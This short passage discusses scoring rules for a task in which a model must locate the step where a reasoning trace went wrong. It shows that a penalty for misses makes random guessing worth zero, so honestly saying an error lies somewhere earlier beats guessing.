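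Exact-match scoring encourages a model to guess a specific step, because it gives no credit to a vague but true diagnosis and some credit to a lucky guess. An alternative would let the model name several steps and score 1/*m* if the origin is among the *m* steps it names. In the pen trace, naming all three steps scores 1/3, but picking one at random also scores 1/3 on average, so this rule alone doesn't favour honesty. Subtracting 0.5 for every diagnosis that misses the origin lowers the average for a random guess to 1/3 − 2/3 × 0.5, which is zero. A model that doesn't know where the mistake is would then do better by writing that there is one somewhere above.
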